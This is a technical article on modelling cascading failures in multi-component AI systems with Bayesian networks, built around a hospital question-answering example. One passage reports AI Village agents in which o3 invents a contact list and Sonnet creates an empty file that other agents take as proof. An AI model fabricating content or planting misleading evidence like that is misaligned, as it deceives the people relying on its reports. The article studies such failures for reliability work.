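# Bayesian networks for cascading failures in AI systems with many components

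## Cascading failures and what a Bayesian network is

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Engineers use these networks to estimate how likely a system is to fail and to work out which part probably caused a past failure. The method suits AI systems with several components, such as a document store, a search step, a language model and an automatic checker, because a fault in one component often makes the next one fail too. A cascade is a failure that causes at least one other failure downstream.

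Suppose a hospital runs a question-answering system for its doctors, and its document store still holds an old guideline that recommends beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack, even when the heart still pumps normally. That advice has since been revised. When a doctor asks about such a patient, the search step returns the old guideline, and the language model writes a clear, confident draft that repeats it. A second model, which checks drafts before release, approves the draft. The doctor receives a wrong answer even though no component has reported an error.

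The drafting step in this story is realistic. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 questions from medicine, law, software and platform policy whose correct answers had changed over time. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly without a document, then showed it one outdated document. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. When the prompt told them to trust the document, a Llama model and a Qwen model abandoned 66% and 75% of their correct answers. Without that instruction, they still abandoned 30% and 37%. Four open models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials, so the problem is that models fail to distinguish current documents from outdated ones.

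Seven variables describe the hospital's system. Each takes the value 0 when things are fine and 1 when something has failed.

| Variable | What the value 1 means | Value in the hospital run |
|---|---|---|
| D | Data fault: the document store holds stale or corrupt material | 1 |
| S | Input shift: the question differs from those the system was built for | 0 |
| R | Retrieval fails: the search step returns pages that do not support the right answer | 1 |
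| M | Routing fails: the question goes to the wrong model or tool | 0 |
| G | The draft answer is wrong | 1 |
| K | The checker would miss an error | 1 |
| Y | A wrong answer reaches the user | 1 |

K describes the state of the checker during a run, so it has a value even when the draft has no errors to catch. In the hospital run, D is the initiating fault, which is the first fault in the cascade. Nothing upstream of it had failed.

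### Why cascades are silent

Nothing in the hospital run crashed. The search step returned a well-formed page and the model turned it into well-formed prose, so a monitor that looks for crashes and timeouts would have recorded a normal run. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this a cascading reliability failure, in which one agent passes on an erroneous output and the next accepts it as valid input. They argue that free-text handovers make such failures more likely, because an error can look valid in more ways in prose than in a fixed form. Building every component on the same base model also makes them more likely, since the components then share blind spots. Agents also tend to lose track of the overall task, so an error can reach the final output without any component comparing the result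 with what the user asked for.

Reid and colleagues give an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, which the other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, while humans repeatedly told them that there was no list.

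When a component fails silently, the source of the error is also hard to find. In the hospital run, the wrong advice first appears as a statement in the draft, so an engineer who reads the output will suspect the language model. But the model might well have answered correctly if the search step had returned nothing. Replacing the language model with a larger one may not help, since Ahmed and colleagues found no systematic effect of model size.

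In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) ran 673 multiple-choice questions through eight versions of a pipeline to measure where errors begin. In the pipeline, a planner proposes an answer, an executor works on it and a critic revises it. Barrak compared the answer after every step with the correct one and traced most of the final errors to the planner, two steps before a user would notice anything. This tracing relied on an answer key, which a system in daily use does not have.

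Barrak's counts suggest that later agents correct more than the small fraction of earlier errors that Reid and colleagues cite the study to support. On one set of exam questions, GPT-4o was wrong as planner in 213 of 526 runs, but the two pipelines that began with it gave only about 84 wrong final answers. The later steps must therefore have repaired at least 129 of the planner's errors. Barrak reports repair rates of roughly 1% to 10%, but these match repairs as a share of all runs, including runs with nothing to repair. It mattered a great deal which models followed the planner. About 60 of the wrong answers came from the pipeline in which GPT-4o filled all three roles, and about 24 came from the one in which Claude and Gemini followed it.

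A result like this can be described with the probability that a component fails given the state of the components that feed it, but not with a separate error rate for each component. Bayesian networks consist of such conditional probabilities.

### The graph, the tables and the product

A Bayesian network starts from a directed graph without cycles, meaning that no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. Each node is a random variable, and a variable with an arrow pointing directly into X is a parent of X. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which lists its probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. A variable without parents needs only one number, its overall probability of failure.

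The arrows in the running example are D → R, S → R, S → M, R → G, M → G, S → K, G → Y and K → Y. They follow the flow of work through the system, and input shift directly affects retrieval, routing and the checker.

To see what the graph contributes, start without it. The joint distribution of the seven variables gives a probability to every possible run, from "everything fine" to "everything failed". Seven variables with two values each allow 2⁷ = 128 different runs, and since the probabilities must add up to 1, 127 of them are free. The rules of probability always allow us to write the joint distribution as a product in which each variable depends on all the variables before it:

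P(D) · P(S | D) · P(R | D, S) · P(M | D, S, R) · P(G | D, S, R, M) · P(K | D, S, R, M, G) · P(Y | D, S, R, M, G, K)

This saves nothing. The seven terms need 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 numbers, which again makes 127. The saving comes from the graph, which lets us strike out of each term everything except the parents:

P(D, S, R, M, G, K, Y) = P(D) · P(S) · P(R | D, S) · P(M | S) · P(G | R, M) · P(K | S) · P(Y | G, K)

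A two-valued variable with k parents needs 2ᵏ numbers, so the terms now need 1 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 4 = 18. To find the probability of the hospital run, we read one entry from each table and multiply:

P(D=1) · P(S=0) · P(R=1 | D=1, S=0) · P(M=0 | S=0) · P(G=1 | R=1, M=0) · P(K=1 | S=0) · P(Y=1 | G=1, K=1)

A variable can be struck out only if removing it makes no difference. *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl, 2011), an encyclopedia article that dates from 1997, defines a variable's parents as a set of earlier variables that, once known, make it independent of all the other earlier ones. This definition uses conditional independence. X and Z are conditionally independent given W if, once W is known, learning Z does not change the probability of X. Each missing arrow is an assumption of conditional independence, and it can be wrong. The example has no arrow from R to K, which means that for a given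 state of S, the checker is equally likely to miss an error whether or not retrieval has failed. A checker that read the same retrieved pages as the drafting model would violate this assumption.

A table of 128 entries is hard to fill in because many of the combinations will hardly ever turn up in a log of a few hundred runs. The problem grows quickly with the number of components. Twenty components have 1,048,575 free joint probabilities, whereas a network in which no component has more than three parents needs at most 160 numbers. People also find the small tables easier to fill in from experience. Pearl (1985), in *Bayesian Networks*, observed that people judge relations between a few propositions quickly and reliably but hesitate over combinations of many. He also pointed out that the small judgements cannot contradict one another, because multiplying the tables together and computing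 any one of the conditional probabilities from the product gives the original number.

### Three patterns of dependence

The arrows also determine which components carry information about which others, before anyone has estimated any probabilities. All of these relationships follow from three arrangements of three variables.

In a chain such as D → R → G, the outer variables depend on each other through the middle one. Stale documents make a wrong draft more likely because they make bad retrieval more likely. If the system had only these three variables, an engineer who knew whether retrieval had failed would learn nothing more about the draft by inspecting the document store.

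S is a common cause of R and M (R ← S → M), so retrieval and routing failures tend to occur in the same runs even though neither component affects the other. The association disappears among runs with the same value of S. Someone relying on a log that doesn't record S could easily conclude that bad routing damages retrieval.

A common effect works the opposite way. In D → R ← S, a data fault and an input shift are initially independent, since knowing that the document store is stale doesn't help predict what users will ask. They become dependent once we know that retrieval has failed. If we then find that the store is in order, input shift becomes the more likely explanation. Learning of a later consequence of R, such as a wrong draft, also makes them dependent. The same pattern can bias the collected data when a team saves only the runs with a wrong released answer, because this selects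 on Y, a common effect of G and K.

*d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl 2013, a conference paper from the late 1980s with a later online date) combines the three patterns into one test. The test determines whether X and Z are independent given a set of known variables by checking every path between them, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A path carries information if every variable on it where two arrows meet head to head is known or has a known descendant, and every other variable along the way is unknown. If no path carries information, X and Z are independent given the known variables. The test finds all the independences that hold whatever numbers the tables contain, and only those. The paper's algorithm takes time proportional to the number of arrows.

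The test matters because the patterns interact, and intuition about a single chain can mislead. In the full graph, knowing R blocks the direct route D → R → G but opens another, D → R ← S → M → G, because two arrows meet at R. If retrieval has failed and an engineer finds the document store in perfect order, input shift becomes more probable, which makes a routing failure, and therefore a wrong draft, more probable too. Learning either S or M as well would block this second path, and the state of the store would then be irrelevant to the draft.

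### Observing a value and setting it

So far, every probability has concerned what we learn by observing a system. An engineer who wants to repair the system needs to know what would happen if somebody changed it. Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, a paper from the mid-1990s, illustrate the difference between observing and changing a system with a garden sprinkler whose use depends on the season. If we see the sprinkler running, we can infer that the season is dry and that it has probably not rained, but we can't infer either if we switched it on ourselves.

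Their notation for setting a variable from outside is do(X=x). Such an intervention cuts the arrows into X, because X no longer responds to its usual causes, and leaves every other table as it was. Suppose a tester deliberately feeds the drafting model outdated pages in order to record what follows, a technique known as fault injection. This is do(R=1). The term for R drops out of the product, and R takes the value 1 wherever it appears as a parent:

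P(D, S, M, G, K, Y | do(R=1)) = P(D) · P(S) · P(M | S) · P(G | R=1, M) · P(K | S) · P(Y | G, K)

Under this intervention, D, S, M and K keep their ordinary probabilities, and only the draft and the released answer can change. Observing R=1 in the log differs because a retrieval failure that happened by itself is evidence of input shift, which also affects routing and the checker. If shift makes all three components worse, wrong answers will be more frequent among logged runs with failed retrieval than among runs in which a tester caused the failure. A team that took the logged figure as the damage done by retrieval would overestimate the benefit of fixing retrieval.

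An analyst can often still estimate the effect of an intervention from a log by comparing runs with and without a retrieval failure at each value of S, then averaging the results, weighted by how common each value of S is. If the log doesn't record S, the same comparison works with M and K together in place of S, because they block both routes by which input shift links retrieval to the released answer, R ← S → M → G → Y and R ← S → K → Y. If the log records none of the three, even an unlimited number of runs may not be enough to determine the effect, and fault injection becomes the better option.

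All of this requires the arrows to represent causes. A graph can reproduce the joint distribution perfectly even when some of its arrows point the wrong way. We can then use it to predict what we will observe, but its predictions of what happens when we intervene will be wrong.

### Pearl's networks and the fault tree

The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others began developing Bayesian networks in the late 1970s. By Pearl's account, the networks were at first a model of how readers combine expectations with the words on the page. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research recalled in Communications of the ACM that people who favoured reasoning with probability were outside the mainstream of AI when Pearl spoke about it at a 1985 conference. Pearl won the 2011 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

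Reliability engineers used fault trees before they adopted Bayesian networks. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted "top event" and works down to its causes, with gates connecting the levels. *Reliability Modeling and Analysis of Communication Networks* (Ahmed, Hasan and colleagues, 2016) explains that one failure below an OR gate is enough to cause the event above it, while an AND gate requires all the failures below it. Releasing a wrong answer resembles an AND gate because the draft must be wrong and the checker must miss the error.

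Every fault tree of this kind is also a Bayesian network. *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (2013) sets out the conversion. Each basic event becomes a variable without parents, and each gate becomes a variable whose table contains only zeros and ones. A basic event that appears in several places in the tree becomes a single variable with several arrows leaving it.

The network can also represent dependence between basic events, which standard fault trees treat as independent. Independence would be a poor assumption for retrieval, routing and the checker when one shift in the questions can degrade all three. *Efficient Inference on Generalized Fault Diagrams* (Shachter and Bertrand, 2013), a paper from the 1980s, proposed a diagram that relaxes this assumption. *Improving the analysis of dependable systems* (2001) compared trees and networks on a computer with redundant processors,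 and listed the ability to reason back from an observed failure to its causes as one advantage of networks.

The tables in a Bayesian network can also hold probabilities between 0 and 1. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (Wilson, Graves and colleagues, 2006) describes a system of three components that works with probability 0.9 when all three work, 0.4 when only the first has failed and 0.05 when only the first still works. AND and OR gates alone cannot express those numbers. AI components need such probabilities too, because an outdated page often ruins the draft but sometimes does not, as in the nine medical questions where GPT-5.5 kept to the right answer.

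## Choosing the variables and drawing the arrows

An engineer can draw a first version of the graph from knowledge of how the system works, before collecting any failure data. Engineers usually start with the data-flow diagram, which shows what each component takes in and passes on.

### From the data-flow diagram to a first graph

The inputs a program uses to compute an output are causes of that output. Paleyes, Guo and colleagues (2023) therefore argued in *Dataflow graphs as complete causal graphs* that a program comes with a finished causal graph if it is made of separate processes that exchange data only through declared connections. In *Causal fault localisation in dataflow systems*, Paleyes and Lawrence (2023) tested the idea in five experiments on three software frameworks. In one experiment, they broke the step in an insurance program that sorts low-value claims into simple and complex.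 An algorithm then worked backwards from the changed payouts and gave the broken step's output the highest score. On average over 20 repeats, it also found the right place in the other four experiments. The graphs had at most 20 nodes, and Paleyes and Lawrence do not consider the method ready for production.

To turn the diagram into a Bayesian network, we make one variable for each output that somebody can judge right or wrong. In the hospital system these are the returned pages (R), the choice of model or tool (M), the draft (G) and the released answer (Y). A step whose output nobody could judge, such as the one that turns a question into a list of numbers for the search, belongs in the same variable as the step after it.

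Failure must be defined exactly enough for two people to agree on whether it has occurred. *KNET* (2013), which describes an early program for drawing these networks, calls this a clarity test. It also requires a variable's states to cover every case and never overlap. "Retrieval fails" does not pass the test, because people could disagree about whether it applies when a search returns five pages and only one contains the current guideline. A rule such as "no returned page supports the right answer" removes that ambiguity.

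Older methods for diagnosing machines use more variables per component. The 1990s paper *A probabilistic approach to hierarchical model-based diagnosis* (Srinivas, 2013) gives each component input nodes, an output node and a "mode" node with states such as "ok" and "broken". The inputs and the mode determine the output exactly. This works for a logic gate, but a language model can answer one question correctly and the next one incorrectly without its condition changing. The hospital network therefore has no mode nodes for retrieval, routing and drafting, and puts the uncertainty into the probability tables for their outputs.

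The graph should also include variables for routing decisions, which determine where work goes next. *EAIR* (2026), a study of AI agents in company workflows, includes a set of tests in which 149 of 240 runs bypassed the reviewer that had the relevant policy documents. Without a routing variable, errors in those runs would be attributed to the reviewer, even though it never received the work. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) notes that the same symptom can come from the agent, the tool or the way the two interact. A variable for the handover, such as "the request reached the tool in a valid form", helps to separate these cases.

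When agents choose their own next step, the system has no fixed diagram, but an engineer can take candidate arrows from records of past runs. *DeFA* (2026) describes a method that links each delegated task to its execution and each tool request to its result. Each record contains only the links that occurred in that run, so the graph has to combine many records.

### Causes that the diagram leaves out

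A data-flow diagram shows that documents and questions enter the system, but not what condition they are in. The modeler therefore has to add data fault (D) and input shift (S) by hand, as variables without parents.

Common causes are harder to spot. Two components built on the same base model share its blind spots even if no data passes between them. A shared prompt, search index or cloud provider can have a similar effect. Paleyes and colleagues wrote that their kind of program requires no assumptions about hidden common causes. That is plausible for the data that components exchange, but shared parts like these can still be hidden common causes.

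A variable for something the components share is only useful if its value differs between runs. If every run uses the same base model, a "base model" variable has only one value and can't explain why some runs fail and others don't. Whether a question falls into a gap in that model's knowledge does vary, so this is the variable to add. For a shared prompt, the variable could be whether the run used a faulty version, and for a provider, whether the service was degraded at the time.

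*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW handled common causes in its first car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. Rain makes obstacles harder to detect and the road slippery, so late detection and long braking distances tend to coincide. A model that treats the two as independent underestimates the risk of a collision. Werling and colleagues recommend including even a weak influence if it acts on several components that are meant to back each other up. Published networks for AI agents often omit common causes. *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (Donaldson, Walker and colleagues, 2026) connects a planner, an evaluator and a generator to an overall result, but includes no variable for data quality, input shift or the shared base model. A later section covers measuring how often agents that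 share a model fail together.

Experiments can shorten a long list of suspected causes, but varying one cause at a time can miss some of them. Werling and colleagues show this with simulated data on how far away a sensor detects an obstructing vehicle. They generated the data from the formula

y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + noise,

where each x is −1 for a low value and +1 for a high one, x₂ is the angle of the obstructing vehicle and x₃ is the speed of the automated car. In the first design, they raised one factor at a time while keeping the others low. After 100 runs, the angle seemed to make no difference, because at low speed (x₃ = −1) the two terms containing x₂ cancel. At high speed they add up to −4x₂. A second design covered all combinations of the factors and detected the effect with only 96 runs. By the same logic, a team that wants to know whether input shift affects retrieval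 should try unusual questions on a stale document store as well as on a clean one.

### How much detail to include

Splitting a component into several variables makes sense if its parts fail for different reasons, call for different repairs and can be observed separately. Otherwise, a single variable is better. *Abstraction in Belief Networks* (2013), a study of medical diagnosis, points out that intermediate variables require probabilities that are typically unobservable, such as the chance that a disease causes some hidden bodily state. Likewise, splitting R into "the search terms were poor" and "the ranking was poor" is only useful if somebody records both.

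Srinivas shows how to keep two levels of detail at once. A component with four parts, each either ok or broken, has 16 possible combinations. Under the rule that the component is broken if any part is broken, 15 of them become the single state "broken". An engineer can then compute with the two-state version and switch to the detailed one when they suspect the component.

A variable needs more than two states when failures differ in degree and the difference matters later in the system. For each sensor, Werling and colleagues combine late detection and errors in position and speed into one continuous variable, the distance at which the sensor has located the obstacle accurately enough. With a threshold, a slightly late detection would count as a total failure, even though late braking still makes a collision less severe. Donaldson and colleagues instead count a stage as failed when its uncertainty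 score exceeds 0.5, so scores of 0.51 and 0.99 become the same state.

In the hospital system, G could have separate states for a draft that omits a detail and a draft that recommends the wrong drug if the checker catches one more often than the other. But extra states make the probability tables larger. G has two parents, so its table needs 4 numbers when all three variables have two states and 18 when they have three. *Refinement and Coarsening of Bayesian Networks* (2013) recommends settling the arrows first, then refining the states step by step from parents to children. A coarser state is preferable when the probabilities of the finer states are consistent with it. Stale and corrupt documents can therefore share a state of D if they spoil retrieval equally often.

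Designers may overlook a possibility however many states they give a variable. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, add an "unknown" state for situations outside the model. In their example, the object in front of a camera system that recognises cars and pedestrians is a car with probability 0.6, a pedestrian with probability 0.3 and something unknown with probability 0.1. An unknown object leads to no detection with probability 0.7 and to an ambiguous "car or pedestrian" result with probability 0.2. (The table gives zero for the remaining results, so these two should add up to 1 and the table must contain a mistake.) The 0.1 is a judgement, because nobody can count events that nobody has thought of. A team can raise it if surprises prove more frequent. S could also have an unknown state for kinds of question that no one anticipated, but the running example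 uses only two states.

### Telling a data fault from a change in the inputs

D and S are easy to confuse because both can produce a poor match between the question and the returned pages. Confusing them can lead to the wrong fix, since a data fault requires repairing the document store, while a new kind of question may require retraining or new material.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose a kind of causal graph for making this distinction. Their example is a company that wants to keep its customers. One model predicts which customers are likely to leave, and another ranks promotional offers for them. The map has three types of variable, which also fit the hospital system:

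| Type | Meaning | In the company | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data variable | What a step produces | Activity figures, risk scores, ranked offers | R, M, G, Y |
| Modulator | A setting or condition that affects how a step works | Parsing errors, age of the data, model version | D, K |
| Random variable | A fact about the outside world, seen only through data | How active customers really are | S |

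Suppose the ranking of offers suddenly changes. The analyst begins with the system view, which contains only the final output of each subsystem. If the change began in the activity figures, the alert goes to the team that runs the data pipeline. That team opens the subsystem view, which shows the individual steps and their modulators. A jump in parsing errors would explain the change and end the search. But if the daily activity counts had already changed when they entered the pipeline, the analyst turns to the environment view, which covers causes outside the company's software. A service outage, for example, could have made customers less active. If no known outside cause fits, the source remains undetermined and may still be an internal fault.

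To find where the change began at each stage, the analyst uses an algorithm that compares each variable's distribution given its parents in two periods, such as this week and last week. If activity has fallen only because the company now has more young customers, the distribution of age will have changed, but the distribution of activity given age will not. Leest and colleagues have not yet tested the maps in experiments, and the maps require records that trace individual decisions through the whole system.

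*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, tests how much the distinction matters, using data from a music streaming service. Customers' recorded activity can fall because they listen less, or because the software fails to match them to their listening records and enters zeros. The two look alike in the data, but only customers who listen less become more likely to leave. The researchers simulated both situations and estimated the prediction model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, without using the new outcomes. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

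| What really changed | Assuming the score stayed the same | Assuming customers changed | Assuming a data fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers were less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching failed for half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Choosing the wrong explanation was worse than assuming nothing had happened. Leest and colleagues tell the explanations apart using evidence about the pipeline itself, such as whether the matching succeeded for each record, how old the stored data is and which version of the code ran.

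The hospital's team should likewise measure D from facts about the store, such as the revision dates of its guidelines, and S from the incoming questions, before the search runs. If the team instead inferred both from poor matches between questions and pages, it could not tell them apart, because both cause poor matches.

### A checklist of failures between components

Real incidents can reveal variables that a team has forgotten. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, classified 150 incidents in AI systems with at least two interacting components. They took 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies. Each incident had a documented cause and had either affected users or alerted the staff on call. Two researchers independently noted where each failure began and how it spread, then grouped their notes into 23 types of failure. Their agreement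 was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level), but it was measured after two rounds of reconciling differences.

| Where the failure began | Common types (share of all incidents) | What to consider adding |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (38 incidents) | Outdated index (10.7%); questions drifting away from the documents (7.3%) | Data fault and input shift as parents of retrieval |
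| Generation (31) | Invented content after poor retrieval (8.0%); wrong output format (5.3%) | An arrow from retrieval to the draft; a variable for format if software reads the output |
| Tools (29) | A slow tool holding up the rest (6.7%); a changed tool interface (5.3%) | A variable for each tool's response |
| Orchestration (28) | Endless retries (6.0%); agents starved of resources under load (5.3%) | A variable for reaching the retry limit; heavy load as a common cause |
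| Integration (24) | Data changing type in a handover (5.3%); mismatched text encodings (4.7%) | A variable for whether data arrived intact |

The hospital network leaves out a cause of retrieval failure that occurred in one of the company incidents. A scheduled job re-indexed the documents with a new embedding model, which turns text into numbers for the search, but the system kept using the old model for questions. The average similarity between questions and returned documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. For nine days the system wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents, until a user complained. Neither the documents nor the questions were at fault, so in the hospital network such a run could have D = 0 and S = 0 but R = 1. A team that changes its index often should give R a third parent for this mismatch.

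The percentages cannot go into the probability tables because they are shares of reported failures, and the data do not include successful runs. They may also be atypical, since the company incidents come from a few organisations. Paul and Nandy excluded outages at cloud providers unless the system's design made them worse, so a team has to add these outages separately as a common cause.

### Retries, revisions and conversations

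A Bayesian network cannot contain a cycle, but many AI systems work in loops. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that writes a fix, sees two tests fail, writes a different fix and sees all the tests pass. A data-flow diagram of this agent has a cycle, because fixes affect test results and test results affect fixes. If each fix and test result is drawn separately in time order, there is no cycle, because the first test result affects only the second fix.

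A dynamic Bayesian network gives each round its own copy of the variables, called a time slice. Suppose the hospital's checker could send a draft back for revision. The first draft, G₁, and the checker's state, K, would both have arrows into a new variable V₁, "the checker rejects the first draft". V₁ and G₁ would have arrows into the second draft, G₂. R and M would have arrows into both drafts, since the model works from the same pages each time.

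Unrolling the loop preserves the history of each error, but it requires a log of every attempt and a limit on the number of attempts. The coding agent in the example had no such limit. Dynamic networks also usually assume that each slice depends only on the one before, which is doubtful for a language model that can still read everything from earlier rounds.

The simpler option is to keep only the last accepted output of each stage. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) does this for a group of agents that build insurance models, and leaves dynamic networks to future work. Donaldson and colleagues do the same. Their graphs stay small but cannot show whether a revision repaired an error or introduced one.

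Dropping the earlier attempts can also make a new arrow necessary. Suppose each draft is independently wrong with probability 0.3, the system allows one revision, and the checker never rejects a correct draft. If the checker catches every error, the last draft is wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If it misses every error, no draft goes back and the probability stays at 0.3. The quality of the last draft therefore depends on the checker, so the graph needs an arrow from K to G that it would not need without revisions.

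Some loops never produce an accepted output. Paul and Nandy describe an incident in which endless retries after a malformed tool response cost $2,400 over a weekend. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a separate graph for persistent loops, because arrows from producer to consumer do not capture agents that keep pursuing the same goal without progress. In a Bayesian network, a variable for reaching the retry limit can represent these loops. When two agents talk back and forth, a team can use one slice per turn, or a single variable for whether their final answer is wrong. The single variable does not show which agent made the mistake.

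### The arrows of the running example

The hospital system handles each question in one pass, so it needs no time slices. Its eight arrows have the following reasons:

| Arrow | Reason |
|---|---|
| D → R | The search can only return what the store contains |
| S → R | Unusual questions match the documents less well |
| S → M | The router chooses a model or tool from the question, and its rules suit familiar questions |
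| R → G | The drafting model writes from the returned pages |
| M → G | The wrong model or tool may lack what the question requires |
| S → K | The checker is less reliable on unfamiliar questions |
| G → Y | The released answer is the draft, if the checker approves it |
| K → Y | A wrong draft gets through if the checker misses the error |

Leaving out an arrow also requires a reason. D has no arrow into G because the drafting model receives information from the store only through the returned pages. M has no arrow into R because the search works the same way whichever model receives the question, and none into K or Y because every draft goes to the same checker. The *EAIR* workflow would need an arrow from routing to the final result because routing could bypass the reviewer.

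The most doubtful assumption is that D and S are independent. A new guideline could make the store out of date and, in the same week, prompt doctors to ask new kinds of questions. If this happens often, the graph needs a common cause of D and S.

The network should have no arrow from G to K, even though the draft goes into the checker and the data-flow diagram contains that arrow. K means that the checker *would* miss an error if there were one, whether or not the draft contains one. The arrows G → Y and K → Y already represent the draft passing through the checker. With G → K added, the network could predict that a better drafting model would also make the checker better at catching errors. If the drafting model and the checker share weaknesses, the right addition is a common cause with arrows into both G and K. If K instead meant "the checker approves the draft", the arrow from G would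 be correct, because approval depends on what the draft contains.

The log can seem to support this mistake. Unless a tester plants an error, the team normally learns the value of K only when a draft is wrong. If the log records K as 0 for every correct draft, K = 1 will appear only alongside wrong drafts, and the data will seem to confirm an arrow that results from how K was recorded.

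## Filling in the conditional probability tables

A conditional probability table doubles in length with each additional two-valued parent. In the hospital system, R and G have only two parents each, so an engineer can fill in the four rows of each table one at a time. The table for an agent that reads messages from ten other agents would need 1,024 rows, too many to estimate from a log of several thousand runs.

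Experts struggle to fill in large conditional probability tables consistently. In an example from *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, a variable has three parents with five states each, so the expert must answer 5³ = 125 questions. Consecutive answers tend to agree with each other, but the expert will find it almost impossible to keep answers consistent if they are far apart in the list.

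Engineers often replace the full table with a formula that needs fewer numbers. Each formula relies on an assumption about how the parents' effects combine, and if that assumption is wrong, some of the table's entries will be wrong.

### AND, OR and voting gates

The AND and OR gates of a fault tree need no estimated numbers, because the parents' states determine the outcome. The same is true of a voting gate, which fails when at least a set number of its parents fail. Suppose three models answer the same yes-or-no question and the system releases the majority's answer, which is wrong when at least two models are wrong. If each model is wrong in 10% of runs and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of runs. If a shared flaw makes all three wrong in the same runs, the majority is wrong in 10% of runs. The gate has the same table in both cases,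 so only a common cause elsewhere in the graph can represent the difference.

In the hospital system, Y is an AND gate, so Y = 1 exactly when G = 1 and K = 1. This assumes the checker never damages a correct draft. If it could edit drafts as well as reject them, the rows with G = 0 would need probabilities above zero for Y = 1.

### Noisy-OR

Most connections between AI components are less certain than a gate. Noisy-OR represents them by giving each parent a transmission probability.

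Let X be a component with parents U₁, …, Uₖ, and let cᵢ be the probability that a failure of Uᵢ makes X fail when no other cause is present. The leak probability ℓ covers causes outside the model. *Parameter Adjustment in Bayes Networks. The generalized noisy OR-gate* (2013), a paper from the 1990s, treats the leak as one more, anonymous cause. Noisy-OR assumes that X fails if at least one cause takes effect, and that each cause takes effect independently of the others. X therefore works only if the leak does not take effect, which has probability 1 − ℓ, and no failed parent does, which has probability 1 − cᵢ for each of them. Because these events are independent, we can multiply their probabilities:

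P(X=0 | parents) = (1 − ℓ) · ∏ (1 − cᵢ)

P(X=1 | parents) = 1 − (1 − ℓ) · ∏ (1 − cᵢ)

The product includes only the failed parents. A variable with k parents needs k + 1 numbers, so the agent with ten senders needs 11 instead of 1,024.

Retrieval has a leak probability of 0.02 and transmission probabilities of 0.60 for a data fault and 0.30 for an input shift. Its four rows are:

| Data fault (D) | Input shift (S) | Probability that retrieval fails |
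|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 − 0.98 = 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.608 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.314 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 − 0.98 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.7256 |

The other tables follow in the same way. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Variable | Chosen numbers | Probability of the value 1 |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| S | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| R | Leak 0.02, D 0.60, S 0.30 | As above |
| M | Leak 0.01, S 0.20 | 0.01 without shift, 0.208 with it |
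| G | Leak 0.03, R 0.70, M 0.50 | 0.03 if neither parent has failed, 0.709 if only R has, 0.515 if only M has, 0.8545 if both have |
| K | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.2 without shift, 0.5 with it |
| Y | None (AND gate) | 1 if G = K = 1, otherwise 0 |

The network now needs 12 numbers instead of 18. We can also finish the calculation for the run in which the doctor received outdated advice. Its probability is 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.608 × 0.99 × 0.709 × 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.0038, or about one run in 260.

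The leak makes it easy to get a transmission probability wrong. Suppose we ask an engineer how often retrieval fails when the store is stale and nothing else in the model is wrong. The right answer is 0.608, not 0.60, because causes outside the model can also make retrieval fail. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013), a paper from the 1980s, corrects for this by dividing the probability of success in that situation by the probability of success with no failed parent. The result is 0.392 / 0.98 = 0.40, so the transmission probability is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. Using 0.608 as the transmission probability would count the leak twice.

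*Intelligent tutoring systems by Bayesian nets with noisy gates* (2024) describes noisy-AND, which suits failures that require several things to go wrong together. In a noisy-AND, a parent that works can still count as failed with some probability. Suppose the hospital had a backup document store, and retrieval failed only when neither store could supply the right page. If the main store is down and the backup is running but lacks the page 10% of the time, retrieval fails with probability 0.1.

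### When a failed parent helps

Noisy-OR assumes that a failed parent can never make a component more reliable. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) defends this assumption for medicine, where a disease is typically by definition enough to cause its symptoms. The assumption is less safe for AI components. Suppose a routing failure sends the hospital's question to a model that answers from memory and ignores the returned pages, so a stale page can't mislead it. The draft would then be wrong with probability 0.515 whether or not retrieval had failed. When retrieval fails and routing works, that probability is 0.709, so the routing failure would make the draft more reliable in runs with failed retrieval.

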